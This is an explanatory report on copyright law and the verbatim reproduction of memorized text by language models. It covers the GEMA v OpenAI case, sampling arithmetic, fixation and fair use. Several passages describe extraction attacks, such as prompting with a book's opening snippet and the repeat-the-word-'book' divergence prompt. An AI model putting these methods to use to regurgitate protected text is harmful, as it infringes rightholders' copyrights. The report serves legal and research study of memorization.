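# When a Language Model's Probabilistic Reproduction of Protected Text Counts as Copyright Infringement

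## How a language model reproduces text, and what copyright infringement requires

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using numbers set during training on a very large collection of existing writing. Most of its output matches nothing in that collection. But a model sometimes reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, or nearly so, and if the passage is under copyright, someone may have infringed it.

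GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, used short prompts to ask OpenAI's ChatGPT for the words of well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* gives two examples, which ask for a named song's text or its refrain, and Förster (2026) mentions an accompanying instruction describing the chatbot as an expert on lyrics. The answers included the complete lyrics of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" (SUISA, *Munich AI ruling in summary*, 2025). GEMA sued, and OpenAI replied that its models hold no copies of particular texts, only patterns learned from the training data as a whole, and that the user whose prompt produced an output is responsible for it (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). A Munich court sided with GEMA in November 2025, and the case is on appeal.

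Given the same prompt twice, a chatbot may return a song's lyrics once and something else the next time. Nobody can open the underlying model and find the lyrics stored as readable text. Copyright law developed around books, records and disks, which yield the same work whenever someone reads or plays them. If a model reproduces a protected text only with some probability, is the model itself an unlawful copy, or only its output, and who is liable?

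### From a prompt to a sentence

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may receive a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model further.

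At this stage the model has produced only a long list of probabilities, not text. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token from the list. The software appends that token to the prompt, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes this as two alternating functions: the model turns a sequence of tokens into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the decoding procedure turns that distribution into a single token.

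The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt then gives the same output every time. But Lemley and Cooper note that a change of hardware or numerical precision can alter which token ranks highest, and that commercial services have further sources of variation.

Chatbots usually sample instead. The software picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 appears in about three runs out of ten. After "Harry", a model may usually continue with "Potter" and occasionally with "Truman", and the choice affects everything that follows. The same prompt can therefore give different outputs, even though the model's weights don't change between runs.

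Operators can adjust how the software draws each token. Top-k sampling discards all but the k most probable tokens before drawing, and researchers often set k to 40. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most probable token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches zero. Higher values make unlikely tokens more probable.

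### Why a memorized passage comes out whole

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses this product to measure how readily a model reproduces a given passage. Small differences in token probability compound quickly. If each token has probability 0.99, the model reproduces a 50-token passage (about 37 English words) in full with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If each token has probability 0.9, that falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a 100-token passage, the corresponding probabilities are about 37% and 0.0027%.

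Most sentences in ordinary prose could go on in several reasonable ways, so the token the author chose often has only a modest probability. If each token had a probability of 0.3, a passage of 50 tokens would have a probability of roughly 7 in 10²⁷, which is too low for it ever to appear by chance in practice. In a memorized passage, however, nearly every token has a very high probability. The Munich court relied on this point. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes its finding that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%".

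Decoding settings also matter, sometimes enormously. In the earlier passage, each of the 50 tokens has probability 0.9. If one other token has the remaining 0.1 at every step, the arithmetic gives the following results.

| Decoding setting | Chance of the right token at each step | Chance of the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | about 54% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | about 0.5% |
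| Temperature 2 | 75% | about 1 in 1.8 million |

The weights are identical in all four rows. An extraction probability (the chance that one sampled output after a given prompt reproduces a given passage) is therefore of very little use to a court unless it is reported with the decoding settings.

Greedy decoding doesn't always give a higher figure than sampling. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that under greedy decoding every continuation has a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If 49 tokens of a passage each have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.4, where another token has probability 0.6, greedy decoding always picks the other token and never produces the passage. Sampling at temperature 1 produces it in about 24% of runs. Someone who tested only with greedy decoding would conclude that the passage can't be obtained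 from the model, even though an ordinary user could get it within a few tries.

How much of a book can be extracted from a model varies widely. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone can download its weights, so researchers can compute its probabilities directly). When prompted with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the model generated all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the original. Most of the differences were in formatting or in American versus British spelling. They then tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. With prompts of various lengths, the model generated plausible first-person narration, none of it close to Kadrey's text. The narration did name the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. Training had evidently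 left some information about the book in the weights, but not its wording, or at least not in a form that this procedure could recover.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Lawyers and engineers have used "memorization" to mean several things, which has caused some of their disagreements. Under the definition Cooper and Grimmelmann offer for legal use, a model has memorized a piece of training data when one can reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. This definition excludes picking up an author's style, because a style is not a specific piece of training data, and reproducing a stray phrase, because a phrase is not a substantial portion.

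Reconstruction, in their usage, is obtaining the copy from the model by any means at all. Prompting is one means. Reading the text off the weights directly would be another, if anyone knew how to do it. Regurgitation is narrower: the model generates the copy as output, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is narrower still, because there the user set out to obtain the copy and succeeded. Every extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, and every regurgitation is evidence of memorization. It doesn't work the other way round, since a model may have memorized a passage that no user ever sees. (Lemley and Cooper keep "regurgitation" for unintended reproduction. The wider sense has the practical advantage that nobody needs to establish what the user had in mind.)

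Under these definitions, memorization happens during training and is a fact about the weights. Regurgitation happens later, when someone uses the model, and results from that memorization. Researchers can't yet read memorized text in the weights, so they infer memorization from outputs. A successful extraction is strong evidence of memorization, but a failed one may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong prompt.

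A model can output protected text without having memorized it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a user who types out the first line of *Harry Potter* and tells a chatbot to repeat it. When the chatbot does so, this proves only that it can follow an instruction. Short matches are also unreliable evidence, because a capable model will often complete a common phrase correctly without having memorized any particular source. Researchers therefore conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens. They can also run a negative control, which is the same test on comparable text that cannot have been in the model's training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose counting a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives such unseen text.

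Memorization in this sense and copyright infringement don't always occur together. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast two images. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" can make the image generator Stable Diffusion return a slightly grainy copy of a photograph from its training data, which is memorization. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generated a picture of Darth Vader after a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town, which isn't memorization because no such picture existed to memorize. But copyright can protect a distinctive character as well as a particular image, so the Vader picture might still infringe.

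### What the law asks for

In the United States, copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, to make derivative works such as translations and adaptations, to distribute copies, and to perform or display it in public. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, trace these rights through every stage of building and using a generative model. European law has counterparts, and the Munich case concerned two of them, the rights to reproduce a work and to make it available to the public.

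Under US law, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed". The object must hold the work stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine, for more than a passing moment. A hard disk containing a novel qualifies, even though people need a computer to read it, but a film's projection on a cinema screen does not. The argument about weights begins with this requirement, which lawyers call fixation.

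Copyright protects expression, such as an author's choice and order of words, but not facts or ideas. In the United States, a plaintiff has to prove that they own a valid copyright, that the defendant actually copied from the work, and that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. Courts call this last requirement substantial similarity.

Copyright infringement requires actual copying, so copyright, unlike a patent, doesn't protect against someone independently creating the same work. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew by some magic, that person would be its author and could hold copyright in it. Direct proof of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from the defendant's access to the work and a resemblance too close for chance. This inference can be quite strong for language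 models, because a work's presence in the training data shows access, and fifty matching tokens are hard to explain as chance. In the Munich case, Taylor Wessing reports, the court ruled out coincidence because of the songs' length and complexity. A negative control helps quantify this inference by measuring how often a model would produce such a match without having trained on the text.

Direct infringement in the United States carries strict liability, so a person who copies without permission infringes even if they didn't know they were doing so, although innocence may reduce the damages. German courts can also order an infringer to stop regardless of fault, but they award damages only for intentional or negligent infringement. A developer that tried and failed to prevent memorization therefore can't rely on good intentions alone.

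But strict liability doesn't settle who did the copying. The user typed the prompt, the developer chose the training data and built the model, and a third company may run the service. US law distinguishes direct infringement from indirect liability for someone else's infringement, which requires more than the existence of a copy. Lee and colleagues observe that whether an AI system's creator is indirectly liable can depend on users' prompts. American music publishers are pressing a claim of this kind against Anthropic over lyrics that its chatbot Claude generates in response to users' prompts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*.

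### Fair use and the European mining exception

Copying without permission can still be lawful. The main American defence is fair use, under which a court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. The outcome depends heavily on the facts. Lemley and Cooper list two California decisions from 2025 in which federal judges held that training a language model on copyrighted works was fair use. In one, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge emphasized that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. The same year, a Delaware judge rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross had trained a legal research tool on headnotes from Thomson Reuters and was developing a substitute for Thomson Reuters' product.

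A ruling that training is fair use doesn't automatically extend to the model or its outputs. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues expect courts to judge an output separately from the model, and think it less likely to be fair use. They also expect the analysis of a copy inside a model to differ from that of the copies a developer makes internally during training, especially if the developer releases the weights publicly. That seems right, because two of the fair use factors change. A verbatim chapter on a reader's screen serves much the same purpose as the book and may replace a sale, while a file that never leaves the developer's servers does neither.

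The European Union has a list of specific exceptions rather than a general defence of this kind. The most relevant here is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790. It lets anyone copy works they have lawful access to so that they can analyse them automatically, for example to find patterns and correlations, and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. Rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights, which they must do in a machine-readable way for works on the public internet. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA had made a general reservation of this sort.

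The mining exception depends on the purpose of the copy. Its wording fairly comfortably covers copying a million songs to analyze how German rhymes. The exception is much less likely to apply when the analysis is over and a song's complete lyrics can still be recovered from the weights, and the Munich court held that it does not.

### Training set, weights and output

A protected work may exist as a copy in the training set, in the model's weights or in an output. The training set holds complete, readable digital files. Developers generally admit to making these copies and defend them as fair use or, in Europe, as text and data mining. If a chatbot displays all the lyrics of a protected song, that output reproduces them, however the model generated it. The weights are the difficult case because they encode a probability distribution, which may or may not produce the lyrics when sampled.

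A developer's legal exposure depends heavily on whether the model's weights count as a copy of the protected text. If they do, then in Lemley and Cooper's analysis, making the model reproduced the text, and so does every later download of the model, even if no user ever asks for the text. Fair use might still excuse the copying. If it doesn't, courts can order the model destroyed as an infringing copy, as they have done with bootleg DVDs. If only outputs are copies, the developer's exposure grows with the number of infringing outputs, and the developer can reduce it by preventing them.

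A system's outputs also don't always show what its model has memorized. A production system, meaning a model that a company offers as a service together with its filters and hidden instructions, may block a passage that the model has memorized. A chatbot that searches the web can copy a protected article into its answer even when its weights contain nothing of the article. Engineers call this retrieval. The resulting output may infringe, but it isn't evidence that the model memorized the article.

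This report is about copies in a model's weights and in its outputs. Probability matters for both because the model may reproduce a passage every time, one time in two hundred, or practically never. It doesn't matter in the dispute over the training set, where the files are complete and the same every time they are read.

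## Legal theory: whether weights that may yield a work are a copy of it

As of summer 2026, according to Lemley and Cooper, no American court had decided whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it has memorized. Judges had dismissed the broader claim that every model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Courts in Munich and London, each applying its own law, had reached opposite conclusions about two different models. The American argument therefore starts from two definitions in Section 101 of the Copyright Act of 1976.

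### Two definitions and a file of weights

Section 101 defines "copies" as objects in which a work is fixed, and defines "fixed" separately. The table applies the main wording of both definitions to a file of weights on a company's server.

| Statutory wording | A file of weights |
|---|---|
| "material objects" | The disk that holds the file is a material object. |
| "fixed by any method now known or later developed" | Training can be such a method, although nobody had it in mind in 1976. |
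| "from which the work can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated" | Disputed. Depending on the model and the work, a prompt brings out the text every time, sometimes or never. |
| "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device" | Nobody can read a novel in the numbers, but a computer can run the model. |
| "by or under the authority of the author" | Not met, but no pirated copy meets it either. |
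| "sufficiently permanent or stable" | The weights stay the same between runs. The output may not. |
| "for a period of more than transitory duration" | The file lasts until someone deletes it. |

The wording about the author's authority would defeat every infringement case if courts took it literally. An object would count as a copy only if the author had allowed the work to be fixed in it, and then it presumably wouldn't infringe. Courts have ignored this problem, or perhaps never noticed it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't settle whether weights are copies from the statute's plain meaning, and may have to turn to policy, logic and the purpose of the law. We can learn little about AI from the drafting error, since it applies just as much to pirated paperbacks.

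The word "can" is a more serious difficulty. The computers Congress had in mind gave the same result each time they read the same file. The definition does not specify how often a work must come out of an object, or after how much effort, before someone "can" reproduce it from the object.

The US Copyright Office did not address this difficulty in its 2025 report on AI training. It reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy too. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office had no case law to support this. The reasoning also assumes that the weights contain the work, which is the point in dispute.

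### The argument that memorized text is in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model's weights are a copy of a work whenever the model has memorized it. They read the definition of a copy as functional, so an object is a copy of a work if someone can get enough of the work back out of it. A Blu-ray disc of the film *Barbie* is a copy because a player can show the film from it. A solid-state drive that stores the film at a lower resolution and in another file format is also a copy.

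In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the perforated rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the music, because they were parts of a machine and people didn't read them by eye. Congress brought the rolls within copyright the following year, and later wrote the current definition of a copy broadly enough to cover any storage method. Given this history, Cooper and Grimmelmann see no principled reason to treat weights differently from a PDF, which is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read unaided.

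Weights hold information differently from a PDF, which has its own place on a disk and an index entry recording where it is. A model spreads what it has learned across many weights, and each weight contributes to many outputs. There is no index, so nobody can list the passages a model has memorized or point to the numbers that encode one of them. Cooper and Grimmelmann consider this legally irrelevant because the definition of a copy depends on what people can get out of the object, not on where in the object it is stored.

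Their evidence is indirect and comes from the model's outputs. They argue that if a model outputs a long passage that was in its training data but not in the prompt, the passage can only have come from the weights.

If that is right, a model can hold a text before anyone knows how to extract it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls were too fragile to unroll, and scholars have only recently begun to read them with scans and machine learning, but the writing was there all along. The statute gives this comparison some support. It defines a machine or device as one "now known or later developed", so an object can be a copy even if the equipment for reading it doesn't exist yet.

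### Statistics, toothpicks and video recorders

AI companies often reply that weights hold only statistical patterns, as Anthropic did about its Claude models when music publishers sued it. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept the description but don't think it helps the companies, because patterns can be general or specific. One pattern is that every frame of a certain video format is 3,840 pixels wide, and a much more specific one is that "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening lines of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*. A model that learns enough patterns this specific can output the whole novel.

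In a subtler version of the objection, the copyright scholar Oren Bracha argues that training extracts unprotected "meta-information" about how works are put together, and that physical copying falls outside copyright when nobody enjoys the work's expression through it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that when the same expression reappears in an output, the weights must have carried it there. They think Bracha's argument from the merger doctrine is stronger. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect expression that is inseparable from an idea. On that view, memorizing some expression would be lawful as far as it is necessary for learning general patterns. But researchers still disagree about how much memorization a useful model needs. Merger also normally limits what the plaintiff's copyright covers, so it's uncertain whether a defendant could use it to excuse copying.

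Another objection is that the reproduced text comes from the prompt rather than the model. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that the newspaper should also sue toothpick makers, since you can "find" today's lead article in a toothpick if you measure it at the right point, in the right units, and convert the result into English. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in the toothpick example comes from the person measuring, who must already have the article to choose the measurement. ChatGPT, however, continued the *Times* articles with text that was not in the prompts.

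A 2023 experiment shows this more clearly because the prompt contained none of the copied text. Researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. After many repetitions, the model began producing other text, including a nearly exact copy of an online biography of the fantasy author Holly Black.

Developers have also compared models to video recorders. In *Sony v. Universal*, the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for what customers recorded at home, because a recorder has substantial lawful uses. Cooper and Grimmelmann think the comparison fails because a model contains whatever it has memorized, whereas a recorder doesn't contain the films people might copy with it. *Sony* was also about a manufacturer's liability for its customers' copying, so it may well matter when someone sues a developer over a user's output, but it doesn't resolve whether the product is itself a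 copy.

The same goes for the claim that the user makes the copy. If the weights contain a copy, it was made during training, before the user typed anything. OpenAI called the *Times*'s prompts "misuse", and perhaps a user who works hard to extract an article should be responsible for the resulting output.

### How often the text has to come out

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that weights can contain a copy of a work even though sampling is random. They imagine a jukebox that plays the selected record half the time and otherwise just keeps the coin, and nobody would deny that it contains the record. They add that the probability of producing the work must be high enough to rule out coincidence, since even a monkey at a typewriter has some tiny chance of producing *A Tale of Two Cities*.

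The jukebox example is of limited help because you can open a jukebox and see the record, while a model's outputs are the only evidence that it contains the text. Ruling out coincidence shows that the model has memorized the text. Lemley and Cooper accept this test for memorization but argue that a copy in the legal sense requires something more.

Lemley and Cooper look at older disputes over works that vary from one showing to the next. In 2011 a federal appeals court held in *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* that a garden was not fixed, and so had no copyright, because its plants were always growing and changing. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, because people plan gardens and can largely reproduce them from those plans. The case was about whether the garden qualified for protection, but the same definition of fixation applies to infringing copies. Even if *Kelley* is right,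 a model's weights are much more stable than a garden.

Arcade games are a closer comparison. Each player produces a slightly different sequence of images, but appeals courts held in the early 1980s that the games met copyright law's fixation requirement because many of the sights and sounds stayed the same from one play to the next. By that reasoning, there is a good argument that a model that outputs nearly the same chapter in every run holds the chapter in fixed form.

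In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the court held that map files for a game infringed even though they contained none of the game's artwork. The files contained instructions for building new levels from the game's own images. So instructions for producing protected material can sometimes infringe without containing it. Lemley and Cooper stress, however, that the game already stored those images in an ordinary, fixed form. They contrast this with *No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets by a partly random procedure as the player arrives. They expect a court to say that a planet nobody has visited is not yet in the game.

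A word processor is at the opposite extreme from a filing system. Anyone can use Microsoft Word to produce *Hamlet*, but only by typing out the whole play. Lemley and Cooper conclude from this that what matters is how much a person has to put in to get the work out, which for a filing system is only the name of the file.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Llama 3.1 70B meets this test for the first *Harry Potter* book, because a short prompt produces nearly the whole text every time. They think a court would probably find a copy in those weights, or at least "near-perfect blueprints" for one. Thousands of attempts to extract *Sandman Slim* from the same model produced no sign of the book, so as far as current methods can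 detect, the model contains no copy of it in any meaningful legal sense.

The difficult cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of runs. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to an enormous tree that branches at every token. Suppose that one run in 1,000 follows the branch that matches a book. The other 999 outputs were surely not already stored in the model, because a file small enough for a single computer would then have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It then seems odd to say that the one infringing output was already stored there. On this view, the model contains a set of ingredients, and the copy comes into existence only when the model generates it.

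They acknowledge this argument's weakness. Each of the 999 other outputs might have a probability of only one in 100 million. Another thousand runs would then produce 999 entirely different texts and quite possibly the same passage from the book, so something in the weights clearly distinguishes that passage from the rest.

Whether a work belongs in the difficult group also depends on the decoding method, which is software separate from the weights. A passage with a probability of 0.1% may still be the most probable continuation of its length. Ordinary sampling would take about 1,000 attempts to produce such a passage, but beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability, will often find it on the first attempt with the same weights. Many works that seem to emerge only by luck are therefore not in the difficult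 group. This dependence on separate software needn't trouble a court much, because a film on a disc also requires a separate player, and the statute expressly allows for the aid of a machine.

A more practical objection is that the test's answer for a given model may change as extraction methods improve, which Lemley and Cooper accept. A developer could release weights that nobody can show to be a copy, and learn a year later that they are one. Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that the text was in the weights all along is tidier in theory, but the developer would have had no better warning under it.

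Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the American cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he had no clients as of July 2026. His prediction that some models contain infringing copies is a little more credible because it is unwelcome to such companies. Cooper is an author of both articles, so their agreement about what is in the weights is not independent.

### Compressed files

Lossy compression shrinks a file by discarding some detail, as a JPEG does with a photograph. Lemley and Cooper would still call the result at least a partial copy. A language model is also a compressor in the technical sense, because it takes less information to specify text that the model predicts well. The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven because memorized passages come out sharp.

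Lemley and Cooper think the main difference between a JPEG and a model is that a JPEG gives the same picture every time. Information theory can help judge how much this matters. If a model gives a passage probability p, someone using the model as a compressor needs about log₂(1/p) bits to pick out that passage, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A passage that appears in 60% of runs takes less than one bit, and one that appears once in 1,000 runs takes about ten. The previous section's example of ordinary, unmemorized prose, with 50 tokens at a probability of 0.3 each, takes about 87 bits. A program that favours no text over any other, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would need about 830 bits for the same passage.

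By this measure, a passage that appears once in 1,000 runs is much closer to a stored file than to something typed in Word, because the model supplies nearly all of the information in it and only about ten bits come from chance.

The compression analogy leaves out whether the person sampling the model can recognize the right output. Someone who samples 1,000 continuations usually can't tell which one is correct without already having the book. A researcher who has the book can prove that the model memorized the passage, but a reader hoping for a free copy is left with 1,000 plausible paragraphs. Lemley and Cooper's emphasis on ease of extraction accounts for this difference.

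### Encrypted files and the case for judging outputs

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, develop the idea of retrievability further with the example of an encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds. It contains as much information about the work as an unencrypted PDF, but arguably it isn't a copy, because nobody can recover the work. They also contrast a disk that stores a file with one whose file has been deleted, where an expert might still reconstruct it using prior knowledge and invasive techniques. They argue that extraction experiments don't distinguish between these situations.

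The analogy fails in the *Harry Potter* example, where the "key" is a snippet from the opening of a very famous book, so the weights are more like an encrypted file whose password is public. It works better for a model that yields a text only to someone who already has most of it or who retrains the model first. Even then, the statute's reference to machines "later developed" is a problem for Haviv and colleagues, because someone may yet build a machine that recovers the text.

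Their larger claim is that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model may memorize facts, stock phrases or other material that copyright doesn't protect, so memorization isn't sufficient. Nor is it necessary, because an output can infringe without repeating any training text, as the Darth Vader picture might. They note theoretical results suggesting that some problems can't be learned without retaining information about the training data. But these results don't distinguish an author's expression from other information, so a court can't use them to decide whether what the model retains is protected.

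They also object to how researchers obtain their evidence. A PDF reader is standard software that decodes any PDF, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and depends on the attacker's knowledge and intentions. Haviv and colleagues point out that researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* by prompting with other passages from the book. In the London case against Stability AI, Getty Images got the model to generate its trademark by using prompts that copied the grammar and structure of its real captions. Researchers originally designed such attacks to find privacy leaks, so the attacks show what a model can be made to reveal rather than how it behaves on average.

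For the same reason, Haviv and colleagues compare extraction to brain imaging. Software can use a scan of a person's brain activity to reconstruct a picture they are looking at, but this doesn't prove that the brain contains a copy of the picture, because the software fills in much of it from its own training. They add that the user chooses the prompt and starts the process, and cite an appeals court's statement that direct liability requires more than "mere ownership of a machine used by others to make illegal copies".

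They therefore propose that researchers and courts assess outputs. An evaluator would remove the parts of an output that copyright doesn't protect, compare the rest with the original, and estimate the risk that real use produces infringing text. Developers would then design their safeguards to reduce that risk, and memorized text that never reaches anyone would matter much less.

Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-imaging comparison fails because the causes differ. A scanner records only an indirect trace of the image, which a separate system turns into a picture, whereas in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. Prompts affect whether memorized text appears, but a properly designed experiment rules out the prompt as its source. This argument seems convincing for long passages that continue well beyond the prompt. Haviv and colleagues have a stronger argument when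 they say that proof of memorization is not yet proof of a legal copy, and Lemley and Cooper largely agree.

The two sides also largely agree on policy. Lemley and Cooper would like the law to consider only outputs, but they doubt American law does so now. Courts have applied copyright to unpublished letters, so a work needn't reach an audience to be protected. Since the statute defines copies the same way for protection and for infringement, an infringing copy presumably needn't reach an audience either.

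### Short-lived copies and proposals for reform

The best precedent for ignoring copies inside a machine comes from cases about buffers, where a computer briefly holds small amounts of data while passing them on. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a few seconds of buffering didn't create a fixed copy, and another appeals court had reasoned similarly in 2004. The committee report on the 1976 Act also excluded works captured only momentarily in a computer's memory. An earlier decision, *MAI v. Peak* (1993), supports the opposite view, but Lemley and Cooper think that court ignored this part of the statute.

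These cases fit the text that exists briefly in a computer's memory while a model generates an answer. They fit the weights much less well, because a file of weights can sit on a disk for years. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this, but they find a broader principle in the decisions: a court shouldn't treat a version of a work as a fixed copy if it merely helps to produce something else and nobody can perceive it. That would extend the law considerably, because it mattered in *Cartoon Network* that the data lasted only a few seconds.

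They want a change of this kind because their own test produces results they find unsatisfying. The test can make a developer liable for a copy that no one ever sees. They see no reason to think that open models are more harmful, yet the test exposes companies that publish their weights to more liability than companies that keep them private. Developers also have no practical way to comply in full, because they can't test every work in a training set, license all of them, or reliably remove a memorized work afterwards.

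Lemley and Cooper want to confine copyright to copies that actually reach people. The most direct reform would be for Congress to delete the word "reproduced" from the phrase "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". That might not be enough. If a model will display most of a novel on request, someone can still "perceive" the novel from it with the aid of a machine, so Congress would probably need to change the word "can" as well. Lemley and Cooper also worry that if Congress reopened the Copyright Act, industry lobbying would make it worse.

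Courts could reach a similar result without Congress. They could extend the buffer cases or treat a copy that is very hard to extract as *de minimis*, meaning too trivial to count. Judges have excused film-makers when a whole work, such as a pinball machine, was visible in the background of a scene but viewers would hardly notice it. No court has applied this idea to text hidden in a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found *de minimis* arguments usually fail. They also note that a court might find no deliberate act of copying, since no one at the company decided to keep that particular text.

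### If the weights are a copy

Without such a change, if a court finds that the weights contain a copy, the developer has infringed unless it has a defence. American courts have held that unfinished and intermediate copies can infringe even if the public never sees them. A few memorized pages are enough for infringement if they contain more than a trivial amount of protected expression.

Fair use would then become the main issue. Lemley and Cooper think that many of the arguments that training is fair use also apply to a copy that stays inside the model and only influences new, non-infringing text. But the developer sells access to the model, and the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in its 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. Cooper and Grimmelmann also prefer fair use to a ruling that no copy exists. Fair use is flexible enough that a court could excuse one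 model and not another without denying that the weights contain a copy.

Publishing the weights considerably increases a company's potential liability. Even if the company keeps its model private, it may have many copies on its own servers, each of which could infringe. If it publishes the weights, it makes further copies for outsiders and may also infringe the copyright owner's exclusive right to distribute copies to the public.

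Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets courts order infringing copies seized and destroyed, and the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its works. Courts have discretion over whether to grant such orders, and Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to. A court might prefer to have the developer remove only the infringing text, but removing it completely is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and can damage the model in other ways.

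Developers may not escape this remedy even if weights are not copies. Section 503 also covers plates, moulds, film negatives and other articles "by means of which" someone may reproduce copies. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the argument that this separate category implies a model is merely a tool for making copies, because a photographic negative plainly is a copy of the photograph. But even if a court accepted that argument, a model that produced infringing outputs might still be seized as the equipment used to make them.

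People who download an infringing model also risk liability. On this theory, a company that installs Llama on its own server to sort customer emails would reproduce every book that the model has memorized, and it could be liable even if it had no interest in the books. It also couldn't easily find out which books those are. Lemley, Cooper and their colleagues used more than a year of processor time to test Llama models on about 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 books in Books3. The company's best protection is probably its own fair use defence, since the Warhol decision directs courts to examine each use separately. Sorting emails has nothing to do with the novels in the weights and doesn't replace a sale of any of them. Someone who downloads the same file to read the novels would have a much weaker defence.

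## Legal theory: how much matching text makes an output infringing

A court can decide whether an answer on a screen reproduces a poem by comparing the two texts, without a theory of fixation. It is harder to decide whether the answer contains enough of the author's own expression to infringe. Neither American nor European law sets a number of words that is always safe or always too many.

### How American courts compare two texts

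American courts ignore everything copyright doesn't protect when they judge substantial similarity. Besides facts and ideas, Haviv and colleagues list methods, very short phrases such as titles and slogans, and the stock scenes and themes that a genre more or less requires. In *Nash v. CBS* (1990), an author complained that a television show had used his research on the gangster John Dillinger. He lost because he owned his telling of the history, but not the facts or his theories about them.

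In *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, strictly filtered out unprotected material. The case is one of two covered in IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026). The heirs of a journalist whose magazine article about the US Navy's fighter school led to the film *Top Gun* sued over the sequel. They lost because copyright in the article didn't cover the real school or the general idea of a story about its pilots.

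Courts differ on how to compare what is left. The IPKat's *Ninth Circuit dispensing with intrinsic copyright infringement test* (2026) explains that a plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit must pass two tests. The extrinsic test looks for objective similarities in the protected elements. The intrinsic test asks whether an ordinary reasonable observer, typically a jury, would find the "total concept and feel" of the works substantially similar. Federal courts in New York generally rely on an ordinary observer's impression alone. If the original mixes protected and unprotected material, they use a "more discerning" observer who disregards the unprotected parts.

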